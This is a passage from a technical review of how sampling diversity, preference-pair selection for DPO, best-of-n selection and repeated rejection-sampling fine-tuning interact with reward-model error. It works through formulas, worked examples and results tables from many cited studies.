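$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\beta/\alpha}\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha$ equal to $\beta$ gives ordinary preference training. A larger $\alpha$ flattens the distribution over whole answers, so $\alpha/\beta$ acts as a temperature for whole answers instead of single tokens. Changing this temperature never changes which of two answers is more likely, whereas changing a token-level temperature can.

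Suppose judges prefer a classical geometry proof to one with coordinates 60% of the time, and the original model gives both equally often. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| $\alpha$ | Answers that use coordinates | Chance that at least one of 16 does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 1.7% | 24% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 86% |
| 1 | 40% | over 99.9% |

Raising $\alpha$ makes a solution far more likely to appear among the candidates when only coordinates can solve the problem. But it also lowers the chance that a single attempt uses the classical method, from 98% to 88% and then to 60%, which is a drawback when only that method works.

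In the maths experiment described above, Slocum and colleagues report that, with 128 attempts, Soft Preference Learning's coverage of hard GSM8K problems was 10% above standard DPO's and 4% above that of DPO at a higher temperature. It needed only 84 attempts to match the coverage standard DPO reached with 128. These margins are rough, because the hard group contained only problems that a similar model had needed more than 64 attempts to solve, and probably few of the 200 problems met that criterion. Standard DPO did better on easier problems.

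In chat, Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than raising the temperature did, in all nine combinations of three diversity measures and three quality measures. In six of the nine, it also beat top-k, top-p and min-p sampling. One of the quality scores came from a learned reward model, but that model was not used to select answers.

### Rewarding rare answers that are good enough

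Ordinary preference training often pairs the highest-scored answer with the lowest-scored one. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only how the pair is chosen. The preferred answer is the most unusual one in a group near the top of the score range, and the rejected answer is the most common one in a group near the bottom. A setting $\rho$ determines how much of the score range each group covers.

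Suppose a model gives these six answers to a prompt, and $\rho$ is 30%. The scores span 9 points, so each group covers the 2.7 points at its end of the range.

| Answer | Proxy reward | Model's probability | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20% | top |
| B | 9 | 8% | top |
| C | 8 | 1% | top |
| D | 5 | 10% | neither |
| E | 3 | 15% | bottom |
| F | 1 | 2% | bottom |

Ordinary preference training pairs the highest-reward answer with the lowest-reward one. If the highest-reward answer is already the most common, this makes it more common still. Diverse Preference Optimization instead pairs a rare good answer with a common bad one, which raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second. The paper tests three measures of how unusual an answer is: the model's own probability, word frequency and a judge model.

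Small differences in proxy reward no longer matter within the top group, so reward-model error has less influence. But the rule also favours the rarest answers in that group, which may be the ones the reward model overrates most.

In a test of Diverse Preference Optimization, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented a person's name, birthplace and job 10,000 times. On average, distinct values made up 24% of its valid answers before further training, 8.5% after standard DPO with fresh samples at each step, and 54.1% after the new method. The paper's "45.6%" improvement is the difference in percentage points between the two training methods. Scores from ArmoRM, the open reward model, stayed about the same.

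In another test, the model listed five words for a story with a given title, and ArmoRM's scores determined the top and bottom groups. With $\rho$ at 30%, the lists had 74.6% more distinct words than those from standard DPO, while quality was 6.4% lower. This gain is described in the abstract as an increase in story diversity, but it was measured on the word lists. When Llama turned the lists into full stories, they had only 15% more distinct words than the stories from standard DPO, with 2% lower quality. ArmoRM also supplied the quality scores, so the experiment could not detect answers that ArmoRM overrates.

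### Training for the best of N

Standard training tries to make every single answer good, even when the developer plans to generate many and keep one. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, instead maximise the chance of success after N attempts. If the model gives the correct answer with probability $p$, that chance is $1-(1-p)^N$. Fine-tuning on the logarithm of this chance multiplies each example's ordinary training update by

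$$w = \frac{Np(1-p)^{N-1}}{1-(1-p)^N}$$

When N is 16, the weight is 0.93 if $p$ is 1%, 0.40 if it is 10%, and 0.0002 if it is 50%. Training therefore gives almost no weight to problems that 16 attempts would solve, and leaves the model less certain about them.

The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on MATH. The table shows coverage for different numbers of attempts.

| Training objective | 1 attempt | 4 | 16 | 64 |
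|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.8% | 29.6% | 46.3% | 59.8% |
| N = 4 | 15.2% | 30.5% | 49.2% | 63.8% |
| N = 16 | 14.5% | 30.1% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| N = 64 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 49.4% | 67.6% |

Each model did best at the number of attempts it was trained for. Training for 64 attempts raised coverage at 64 attempts by 7.8 points and lowered single-attempt accuracy by 2.3 points. But the models were trained on final answers without worked solutions, so some of the extra coverage may come from spreading guesses over more plausible numbers.

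For best-of-N with a graded reward, the method uses reinforcement learning and weights each answer by $N P^{N-1}$, where $P$ is the probability that a random answer gets a lower reward. Best-of-N selection multiplies an answer's probability by the same factor, so the highest-scored answers dominate the training. This would be risky with a learned reward model, because the answers with the largest weights would be those whose scores are most likely to contain large errors.

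Ousherovitch and Tewari tested this version on a model that generates proteins, with a reward calculated from how strongly each protein repels water. In a task where the protein had to balance the properties of another, the model trained for the best of 4 averaged a reward of 5.8 on one attempt, compared with 7.3 for the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. With 16 attempts, the best protein from the model trained for the best of 4 averaged 9.9, compared with 8.6 for the other model.

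### Better candidates or only different ones

A wider spread of quality is useful only if it comes from better answers. If a new sampling method raises the success rate on a hard problem from 0% to 5%, the within-prompt spread rises from 0 to 0.22, and the best of 16 answers is correct 56% of the time. If the method instead lowers the success rate on an easy problem from 100% to 95%, the spread rises by the same amount, but selection can only make up for the new mistakes.

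Zhang and colleagues give a real example of the second kind. On questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a US state", verbalized sampling raised the share of possible correct answers that appeared at least once in 100 responses from 10% to 67%. The share of responses that were correct fell from 100% to 96%. That variety could be valuable in a training set, but best-of-n gains nothing by choosing among equally correct states.

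The table separates evidence of better results from evidence of greater variety, and shows what role a learned reward model played.

| Method | Evidence of better results | Role of a learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Higher coverage on hard maths at large n | None |
| Verbalized sampling | More useful maths questions for training | None |
| Intent-factored generation | Higher coverage on maths and code | Measured quality in chat |
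| Base-model drafts | More useful training examples | None |
| Soft Preference Learning | Higher coverage on hard maths | Measured quality in chat |
| Diverse Preference Optimization | None beyond variety at similar scores | Sorted story answers for training and measured quality |
| Compute Aligned Training | Higher coverage on maths, higher best score for proteins | None |

The strongest evidence that more varied candidates are useful is for methods that raise coverage, and it comes from experiments that checked candidates against answer keys or program tests. None of these experiments used a learned reward model to pick the final answer from those candidates.

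Whether intents help on LiveCodeBench depends on how well the reward model chooses among the programs. With ten programs per problem, a perfect scorer would solve 55 problems with intents and 48 without, while a random choice would solve about 30 with intents and 34 without. Among the problems with at least one working program, about 55% of the programs work with intents and 71% without, so a working program is harder to pick with intents. To solve as many problems with intents as without, the reward model must pick a working program for these problems at least 87% as often as it does without them.

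## How to choose response pairs for preference training

Preference training keeps two candidates instead of one: a chosen answer, usually the highest-scored, and a rejected answer, usually the lowest-scored.

In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the developers sampled four answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1 and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, score them. They paired the highest-scored answer with the lowest, breaking ties at random. To limit bias towards a particular length, they dropped any pair in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *BEACON* (2025) paired the best and worst of 16 answers and dropped a prompt if all 16 had the same score. Reward models seldom give different texts exactly the same score, so this rule probably removes few prompts except those for which all 16 answers were identical.

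### How direct preference optimisation uses a pair

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023 as a way to train on preference pairs without reinforcement learning. For a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\Big)$$

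$\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its starting point. The bracket measures how much more the chosen answer's probability has risen during training than the rejected one's. It starts at zero, so every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss formula does not include the reward model's scores. A pair of answers scored a hundredth of a point apart starts with the same loss as a pair scored ten points apart, so the size of the gap matters only when the developer selects the pairs.

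What the model learns depends on how the two answers differ. Suppose the chosen answer is "The answer is 150 minutes" and the rejected one is the same except that the number is 130. The words before the number have the same probability in both answers and cancel, so training acts mainly on the number. If the pair is "150 minutes" and "It comes to 150", both answers are correct, and the model can learn only to prefer one wording.

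*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the ideal case, DPO multiplies each answer's starting probability by a power of the ratio between how often it is chosen and how often it is rejected. If the chosen and rejected answers have the same distribution, the model learns nothing. DPO also does not directly raise the probability of a good answer that appears in none of the pairs.

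### Errors in close pairs and in extreme pairs

When candidates are close in quality, reward-model error determines many of the labels. Suppose again that quality within a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, so real quality differences account for 14% of the variance in scores. The table shows the results of pairing the highest-scored and lowest-scored answers from increasingly large candidate sets.

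| Candidates | Average gap in score | Part due to quality | Part due to error | Pairs labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 62% |
| 4 | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 71% |
| 16 | 1.90 | 0.26 | 1.64 | 84% |
| 64 | 2.52 | 0.35 | 2.18 | 90% |

A larger set makes the labels more reliable, but error still accounts for 86% of the gap. Training on a correctly labelled pair can therefore still reinforce the reward model's errors. If the reward model overrates bold text, for example, the chosen answer may be only slightly better but much more likely to contain bold text. Varied candidates reduce both problems. With a spread of 1, the best and worst of only four answers are in the right order about 97% of the time, and quality accounts for 80% of the gap.

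These figures assume normally distributed errors. With heavy-tailed errors, the share of the gap that comes from error would grow with the number of candidates.

### Training a reward model on the best and worst of 64

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) used extreme pairs to train a reward model rather than a language model. They trained a first preference model on half of the human comparisons in a dataset of Reddit summaries. An 11-billion-parameter model then wrote 64 summaries of each of the remaining posts, and the preference model picked the best and worst in a knockout tournament. The researchers trained a new reward model on equal parts of human and synthetic pairs.

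Each reward model was tested on held-out human comparisons and used to select the best of 64 summaries. A separate judge model compared the selected summary with a single summary generated without selection.

| Synthetic pairs added | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of selected summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random answers | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best of 64 and a random answer | 69.5% | 87.0% |
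| Best and worst of 64 | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Training on pairs of random answers slightly hurt the reward model, as one would expect if many of the labels were wrong. Training on the best and worst of 64 answers raised accuracy by 1.6 points and the win rate by 5.2. The preference model that labelled the pairs was 72.5% accurate, so the new reward model only matched it on human comparisons. The gain in win rate matters more for best-of-n, and may have come from training on the same kind of summaries that the reward model later ranked.

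Pace and colleagues also prove that if the preference model's probabilities are never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, then with enough candidates, the pair made up of the highest- and lowest-scored answers is labeled correctly with probability at least $1-2\epsilon$, or 80% when $\epsilon$ is 0.1. But the proof assumes that the language model can produce two answers of which one is certain to be preferred, which may not hold when its answers are all alike. It also assumes there are none of the rare, very large errors that selection from a big set tends to find. The researchers saw no reward hacking with up to 64 candidates.

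### Which two answers to pair

Best-against-worst pairs worked less well for training the language model itself. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on pairs selected by ArmoRM. The trained model's length-controlled win rate (the share of comparisons it won against a reference model, corrected for answer length) was 45.2% with 5 candidates per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

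To find better pairs, the researchers sampled 200 answers to each prompt and calculated the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of their scores. They took the highest-scored answer, the lowest-scored answer, and those with scores closest to $\mu-2\sigma$, $\mu-\sigma$, $\mu$, $\mu+\sigma$ and $\mu+2\sigma$. These seven answers form 21 pairs, so they built a dataset for each and trained 21 models from each of four starting models. Choosing the answer at $\mu+2\sigma$ and rejecting the one at $\mu-2\sigma$ usually worked best. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a win rate of 48.2%.

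A smaller test with 400 answers per prompt gave similar results. The table shows the win rates for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Rejected answer | Highest-scored answer chosen | Answer at $\mu+2\sigma$ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-scored | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% | not applicable |

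Every pairing raised the model's score above the 23.8% it had before training. One of the paper's tables lists that starting score as 16.6%, which appears to be a copying error, since it matches a different model's result. The pairings that helped least put two high-scoring answers together, as expected from the argument about close pairs.

Using the lowest-scored answer as the rejected one did a lot of harm, while using the highest-scored answer as the chosen one did little. The opposite would be more likely if overrated answers were the main problem. Perhaps the lowest-scored answers had such obvious faults that they taught little about the difference between ordinary and good answers. Xiao and colleagues did not measure the answers' true quality, so their results cannot separate this explanation from reward-model error.

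They attribute the decline to overfitting and point out that best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss, which is consistent with those pairs being easy to tell apart. Their mathematical argument is weaker because it puts the reward model's score gap into the DPO loss, which does not contain that gap.

They recommend choosing the best of all n answers and rejecting the worst of five random ones, as a stand-in for an answer scoring $\mu-2\sigma$. With normally distributed scores, the worst of five averages only $\mu-1.16\sigma$, but the table suggests that rejecting answers at that level would work almost as well. Performance generally improved as n rose from 5 to 200, although Llama-3-8B-Instruct's declined slightly after 100. The gain is modest for the extra sampling, since the 49.1% in the table took 80 times as many samples as the 45.2% from best-against-worst pairs with five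 candidates, and an earlier study had reported 48.2% with five.

The decline beyond 20 candidates does not contradict *West-of-N*. Pace and colleagues trained a reward model to rank answers, mixed in an equal number of human comparisons, and worked with short summaries. Any of these choices could make extreme pairs less harmful.

### How large the gap in scores should be

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *AIR* that moderate score gaps worked best. They collected answers from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and a pool of other open models, and had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score each answer from 0 to 9. They then trained the Tulu model with DPO on sets of 30,000 pairs. Pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 gave an average benchmark score 1.3 points higher than pairs that differed by 1, and 5.4 points higher than pairs that differed by 4 or more.

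He and colleagues found large gaps more harmful than small ones, while Xiao and colleagues found the reverse, but the two studies used different scales. A one-point gap on a ten-point scale may be a visible difference in quality, whereas two of one model's better answers may be almost equally good. A four-point gap between answers from different models may often mean that one of them failed completely. A "moderate" gap therefore has no fixed size, and a developer who changes the scorer or the source of candidates needs to test the gap again.

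The quality of the chosen answer mattered more. With the distribution of gaps held constant, pairs whose chosen answer scored 8 or 9 beat those whose chosen answer scored 6 or less by 9.4 points. Pan and colleagues similarly found that better chosen answers consistently improved DPO, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. This agrees with the middle of the table above, where moving the rejected answer from $\mu-2\sigma$ to $\mu$ lowers performance by only 0.9 points when the highest-scored answer is chosen. The rejected answer matters most when it is nearly as good as the chosen one or is the worst of a very large set.

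He and colleagues also found that training on prompts where different models' answers had similar scores worked better than training on prompts where the scores varied widely, by 4.6 points on one benchmark. A wide spread of scores across models is therefore not always desirable, although the prompts with similar scores may also have had better answers overall, which could explain some of the difference.

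### The model's own answers or outside ones

Candidate responses can come from the model being trained or from other models. Sampling from several other models usually gives more variety, but the responses may be unlike anything the model being trained would produce.

*Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sources over two rounds of DPO. The outside answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with answers from several models. The same preference model labelled all the pairs. The table shows the percentage-point change in length-controlled win rate from one round of training.

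| Model | Previous round | Outside answers | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | none | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | outside answers | +0.1 | +12.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | none | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Zephyr-7B | outside answers | +3.0 | +12.5 |
| Phi-2 | none | +0.2 | −1.6 |
| Phi-2 | outside answers | +0.5 | −1.1 |

Llama, which had already had extensive post-training, always gained more from its own answers. Zephyr, which had only been fine-tuned, gained more from outside answers at first, then more from its own. Phi-2, a small model, did slightly better with outside answers.

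Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model rarely produces good answers, so it needs varied examples of what people prefer. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already produces good answers and benefits most from high-quality pairs that help it refine those answers.

To separate the effect of variety from that of source, Zephyr was trained on answers from Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback answers but less varied. Zephyr gained only 5.4 points from them in the first round, compared with 12.7 from UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, it gained 8.6 points from Llama-3's answers and 3.0 from more UltraFeedback answers. This supports the two-stage explanation, but less varied answers also produce closer pairs with less reliable labels, so variety may have helped by making the labels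 more reliable.

The researchers propose choosing the source by having a preference model compare the model's own answers with outside answers to the same prompts, then using whichever source wins more often. Before training, Llama's own answers won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr's won 40% and Phi-2's won 23%, and the test correctly predicted the better source for all three. The paper's formula for this score is reversed, but its algorithm and results make the meaning clear. The test failed for Zephyr after one round of training on its own answers. Its answers then won 58% of comparisons, but outside answers still gave the larger gain, 8.5 points against 5.5.

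Other evidence favours a model's own answers. In *CroCo* (2026), EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points when trained on answers from Aya-3B, much less than when trained on its own. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the answers and not to data quality, because the gap appears whichever model supplies the outside answers. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) adds a theoretical reason to sample new answers after each update. It proves that a learner that uses only the starting model's answers has an exponentially larger overhead in the worst case.

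Pairing the model's own answers with outside answers can work better than using either source alone. For each prompt, He and colleagues paired one of the model's own answers with each of four outside answers and chose the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This beat outside answers alone by 1.4 points and the model's own answers alone by 2.6. But the advantage disappeared when one source always supplied the chosen answer. On three benchmarks, the mixture averaged 29.4, compared with 23.4 when the model's own answer was always chosen and 15.9 when it was always rejected. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned to recognise the source instead of the quality, much as in the safety experiments with GPT-4o's answers.

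### Wrong answers from smaller models

A model's own mistakes may also be too close to the right answer. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, tested this with programs, using unit tests to confirm that every chosen answer worked and every rejected one failed, so reward-model error did not affect the labels. They first fine-tuned Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on programs by GPT-4o, then trained the models with DPO. The chosen program always came from GPT-4o, and only the source of the rejected one varied.

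Rejected programs from smaller models gave better results than the trained model's own failures in all 18 combinations tested. The 14-billion-parameter model's average pass rate rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when the rejected programs came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model instead of a model of its own size.

Cai and colleagues illustrate the likely reason with a task that requires the largest number in a list. A program that returns the smallest number gets the main idea wrong, while one that returns the larger of zero and the maximum fails only when every number is negative. Using the second program as the rejected response gives DPO less contrast with the correct program. Results improved for every source when the researchers chose rejected programs that the trained model was unlikely to write.

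Rejected programs still worked better than gibberish of the same length when they were paired with the wrong prompts and their tokens were shuffled. Some of the benefit therefore comes from general features of code rather than from correcting a particular mistake.

These results agree with *AIR* that always choosing outside answers and rejecting the model's own is a poor design, but they disagree about fixed sources in general. GPT-4o's programs should be easy to tell apart from a 1-billion-parameter model's, yet training on those pairs worked well. The earlier fine-tuning on GPT-4o's programs may have helped by making the chosen answers familiar, and unit tests make it less likely that style is mistaken for quality. Neither study tested whether the same design would work on open-ended questions after similar fine-tuning.

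## What repeated selection and retraining do to diversity

A model trained on the selected answers generates the candidates for the next round, so each later round starts from a distribution that earlier rounds may already have narrowed.

### What rejection-sampling fine-tuning keeps

Some developers keep the highest-scored answer to each prompt, and others keep every answer that passes a correctness check. In *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026) trace the second method to Yuan et al. (2023) and note that developers now use it widely, often as a warm-up before reinforcement learning.

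Suppose 60% of a model's correct solutions to a problem use algebra and 40% use a table. A correctness checker keeps both kinds in proportion, so if a student reproduces the kept answers exactly, the ratio stays 60:40 after the first round and after a second. Selecting with a reward model that scores algebra slightly higher shifts the balance toward algebra in every round.

Small samples also reduce variety, even without a reward model. If the developer keeps m random correct answers to a prompt and the student reproduces their frequencies, the chance that two of its answers differ falls by an average of 1/m of its value each round. With four kept answers, an initial chance of 48% falls on average to 36% after one round and 27% after two. With one kept answer, it falls to zero after the first round. Real models lose less variety because they learn from thousands of prompts at once, and some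 of the answers kept across those prompts will use a table.

### Several rounds with one reward model

Let $F(s)$ be the probability that a random answer scores no higher than $s$. The best of n answers scores no higher than $s$ only if all n do, which has probability $F(s)^n$. If the student reproduces the selected answers exactly, this becomes its own distribution, and the best of n of its answers has the distribution $(F(s)^n)^n = F(s)^{n^2}$. After k rounds the exponent is $n^k$:

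$$k \text{ rounds of best-of-}n \;=\; \text{one round of best-of-}n^k$$

Three rounds of best-of-4 selection and retraining are equivalent to best-of-64, but they use 12 samples per prompt instead of 64. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on this identity and recommends a small n, such as 2, because a large n takes more compute and can eventually cause overoptimisation. But a small n does not limit the total amount of selection, since ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024. In the earlier example, where true quality peaked at about 43 candidates, three rounds of best-of-4 would pass the peak. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 4 to 64 answers per prompt as typical and calls repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning "completely stable". That is hard to accept, because two rounds of best-of-64 are equivalent to best-of-4,096.

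The next table applies the identity to the normal model, with a within-prompt spread of 1 and reward-model errors with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent single round | Spread of proxy reward | Spread of true quality | Total proxy gain | Total true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | best-of-4 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
| 2 | best-of-16 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
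| 3 | best-of-64 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 2.62 | 2.10 |

The real share stays at 80% throughout because selection depends only on the score, so it cannot change the average quality of answers with a given score. The spread does shrink, which reduces the gain from each new round, from 0.92 in the first to 0.52 in the third. The spread of true quality never falls below 0.45, because answers with the same score still differ in quality in ways this reward model cannot detect.

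### Several rounds with fresh errors

Now suppose the errors are new in every round and unrelated to the old ones. Let $a$ be the within-prompt spread, $s$ the real share, and $v$ the variance of the maximum of n standard normal draws, which is 0.492 for n = 4. A share $s$ of the variance in quality shows up in the scores, and selection multiplies that part by $v$. The scores miss the rest, so selection leaves it alone. The new variance is

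$$a^2\big[sv + (1-s)\big] = a^2\big[1 - s(1-v)\big]$$

In the first round $s$ is 0.80, so the variance falls from 1 to 0.59. The standard deviation of the errors stays at 0.5, so the next real share is 0.59/(0.59 + 0.25), or 70%. The table continues the calculation, with a normal distribution refitted after each round. The refit is approximate because the maximum of several normal draws is slightly skewed.

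| Round of best-of-4 | Spread of true quality before it | Real share | True gain | Gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 80% | 0.92 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 60% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 51% | 0.38 | 0.36 |

By the fourth round, about half of the rise in proxy reward is error. Errors that are new each round are still no worse than fixed ones, since the total true gain over three rounds is about 2.1 in both cases. With a fixed reward model, however, the error favours the same features every round, such as bold text, and builds up to 0.52, while new errors favour different features each time.

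The fixed case fits a pipeline that trains one reward model and uses it for every round. The fresh case fits a pipeline whose scores are very noisy, or one that trains a new reward model each round on unrelated preference data. Most pipelines that retrain their reward model probably fall in between, because similar annotators pass on similar biases, such as typicality bias.

Both calculations assume that errors are normally distributed and constant in size, and heavy tails would make the results worse. They also assume a perfect student that never finds an answer its predecessor could not have given. When Sessa and colleagues trained a summarisation model towards best-of-8, plain fine-tuning on the selected answers raised its reward less than an objective that also penalised answers best-of-8 would rarely give. Ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning therefore probably changes the model more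 slowly than the identity implies.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment closest to the fresh case, but used reinforcement learning instead of best-of-n. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences from a 7-billion-parameter gold model on the current model's answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model, and optimised a 410-million-parameter model against it.

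The gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, and improvement levelled off after the third. The real share did not seem to fall, but the best setup removed both causes of such a fall. It trained each reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far, which reduced the errors, and restarted the language model from its original fine-tuned version, which restored the spread. Models that continued from the previous round's version lost entropy and did not recover once they had overoptimised.

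### Does coverage fall during training?

If training narrows a model's answers, accuracy on one attempt (pass@1) can rise while coverage over many attempts (pass@k) falls. Suppose a model solves each problem 40% of the time. After training, it solves 60% of the problems 95% of the time and the rest 1% of the time. Pass@1 rises from 40% to 57%, but pass@32 falls from almost 100% to 71%.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, for ten epochs on 30,000 rephrased maths problems with solutions. Pass@1 kept improving, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier and then declined. They also sampled 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem from successive versions of the Gemma model. The solutions became less varied in their final answers, sequences of arithmetic operations and meaning,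 with the model converging on one line of reasoning per problem. No reward model selected the training data, so prolonged fine-tuning on a narrow task can be enough to reduce diversity.

They also prove two results about reinforcement learning in a simplified setting with several equally good methods and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, training ends up using only one of the good methods, because whichever gets an early lead keeps gaining. With the penalty, the good methods keep their original proportions, so training preserves the variety among them but doesn't increase it.

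In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in four published reasoning models and found no consistent collapse. The table shows the percentage-point change from each model's starting model on three sets of competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@10 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@10 | AMC 2023, pass@1 | AMC 2023, pass@10 |
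|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.0 | +1.4 | −0.9 | +0.4 |
| DeepScaleR | +9.0 | +0.2 | +4.4 | +2.2 | +6.1 | −1.7 |
| II-Thought | +2.5 | −3.6 | +0.8 | +1.2 | +6.3 | +0.2 |
| S1.1-7B | +5.7 | +13.5 | +11.9 | +10.4 | +5.8 | +9.7 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues write that pass@k dropped only alongside pass@1, but in their figures both declines in pass@10 came with gains in pass@1. Of the three models trained with reinforcement learning, they credit only DeepScaleR with robust improvement, and it gained less in pass@10 than in pass@1 on every test. Narrowing would produce this pattern, although a pass@10 near 100% has little room to rise in any case. Each test has only 30 or 40 problems, so one problem is worth about three percentage points and these small declines don't mean much.

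S1.1-7B's developers fine-tuned it on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, rather than using reinforcement learning, and its coverage rose sharply. Solutions from outside can add methods that a model's own selected answers would not contain.

The two studies differ in almost every relevant way. Dang and colleagues trained small models for a long time on one kind of problem and tested them on the same kind. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested finished models, some of which had barely changed, and did not measure the variety of their solutions. They also stopped at ten attempts, which is too few to show much of a loss of rare solutions. If a problem's success rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, pass@10 falls by about 9 percentage points and pass@100 by about 54. The number of attempts cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Dang and colleagues saw a decline at four attempts.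 The fairest reading is that fine-tuning can reduce coverage but does not have to, and that the tests in *A Sober Look* are too small to detect a moderate loss.

Dang and colleagues also found a remedy that takes little compute, which is to average the final model's weights with those of a version saved after the first epoch. The averaged model had higher pass@1 and pass@k. When a learned reward model or a majority vote picked among its answers on MATH500, results were 5% to 7% better than for the final model alone. This is rare evidence that keeping variety helps when a learned reward model selects the answer, though the averaged model's individual answers were also better.

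### Training on distinct approaches

Gurung and colleagues put variety into the training data. They prompted Qwen3-4B for several approaches to a programming problem, then had it write a full solution for each. They generated the approaches either with verbalized sampling, which they applied to approaches instead of finished answers, or with GROOT, in which the model writes a tree of decisions, such as which algorithm and data structure to use, and follows different paths through it. They removed any solution that referred to the suggested approach and trained the model to produce the rest from the problem alone.

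Training used only problems that the original model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four samples per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the 1,833 training problems at least once, and independent sampling solved 42. The table gives average coverage on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and OJBench.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
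| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| 4 independent samples, correct only | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| 64 independent samples at temperature 1.5, correct only | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 4 from GROOT, correct only | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| 4 from GROOT, incorrect only | 1.1% | 5.0% | 12.8% |
| 4 from verbalized sampling, correct only | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |
| 4 from verbalized sampling, incorrect only | 1.1% | 5.4% | 14.8% |

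Sets of failed programs that tried different approaches made better training data than correct programs from independent sampling. Gurung and colleagues conclude that diversity can matter more than correctness, but the amount of data could also explain the result. Independent sampling solved 42 problems with four attempts each, so it supplied at most 168 correct programs, while the sets of failed programs could have held about 7,000.

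In a second task, planning the next passage of a story, the researchers used training datasets of equal size. They counted a plan as good if it made the real passage at least 10% easier for a model to predict. The trained model produced a good plan within eight attempts for 10.6% of passages after training on GROOT's good plans, 7.5% after training on GROOT's worst plans, and 6.8% after training on good plans from independent sampling. Variety still helped, but training on GROOT's worst plans was only slightly better than training on good plans from independent sampling.

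Part of the benefit remained after reinforcement learning. Pass@64 on the two outside benchmarks was then 18.0% for the GROOT model, 16.0% for the verbalized-sampling model and 10.9% for the model trained on four independent samples. The verbalized-sampling model's coverage on those benchmarks had fallen from 17.5%, while its coverage on test problems from the training collection had risen from 30% to 38%.

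In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on its own solutions to programming problems without checking whether they were correct. The model wrote five solutions to each problem in sequence. It could see its earlier solutions and was told to do something different. They then fine-tuned it on all five as if it had written each one independently. They trained a control model on five solutions that were written independently.

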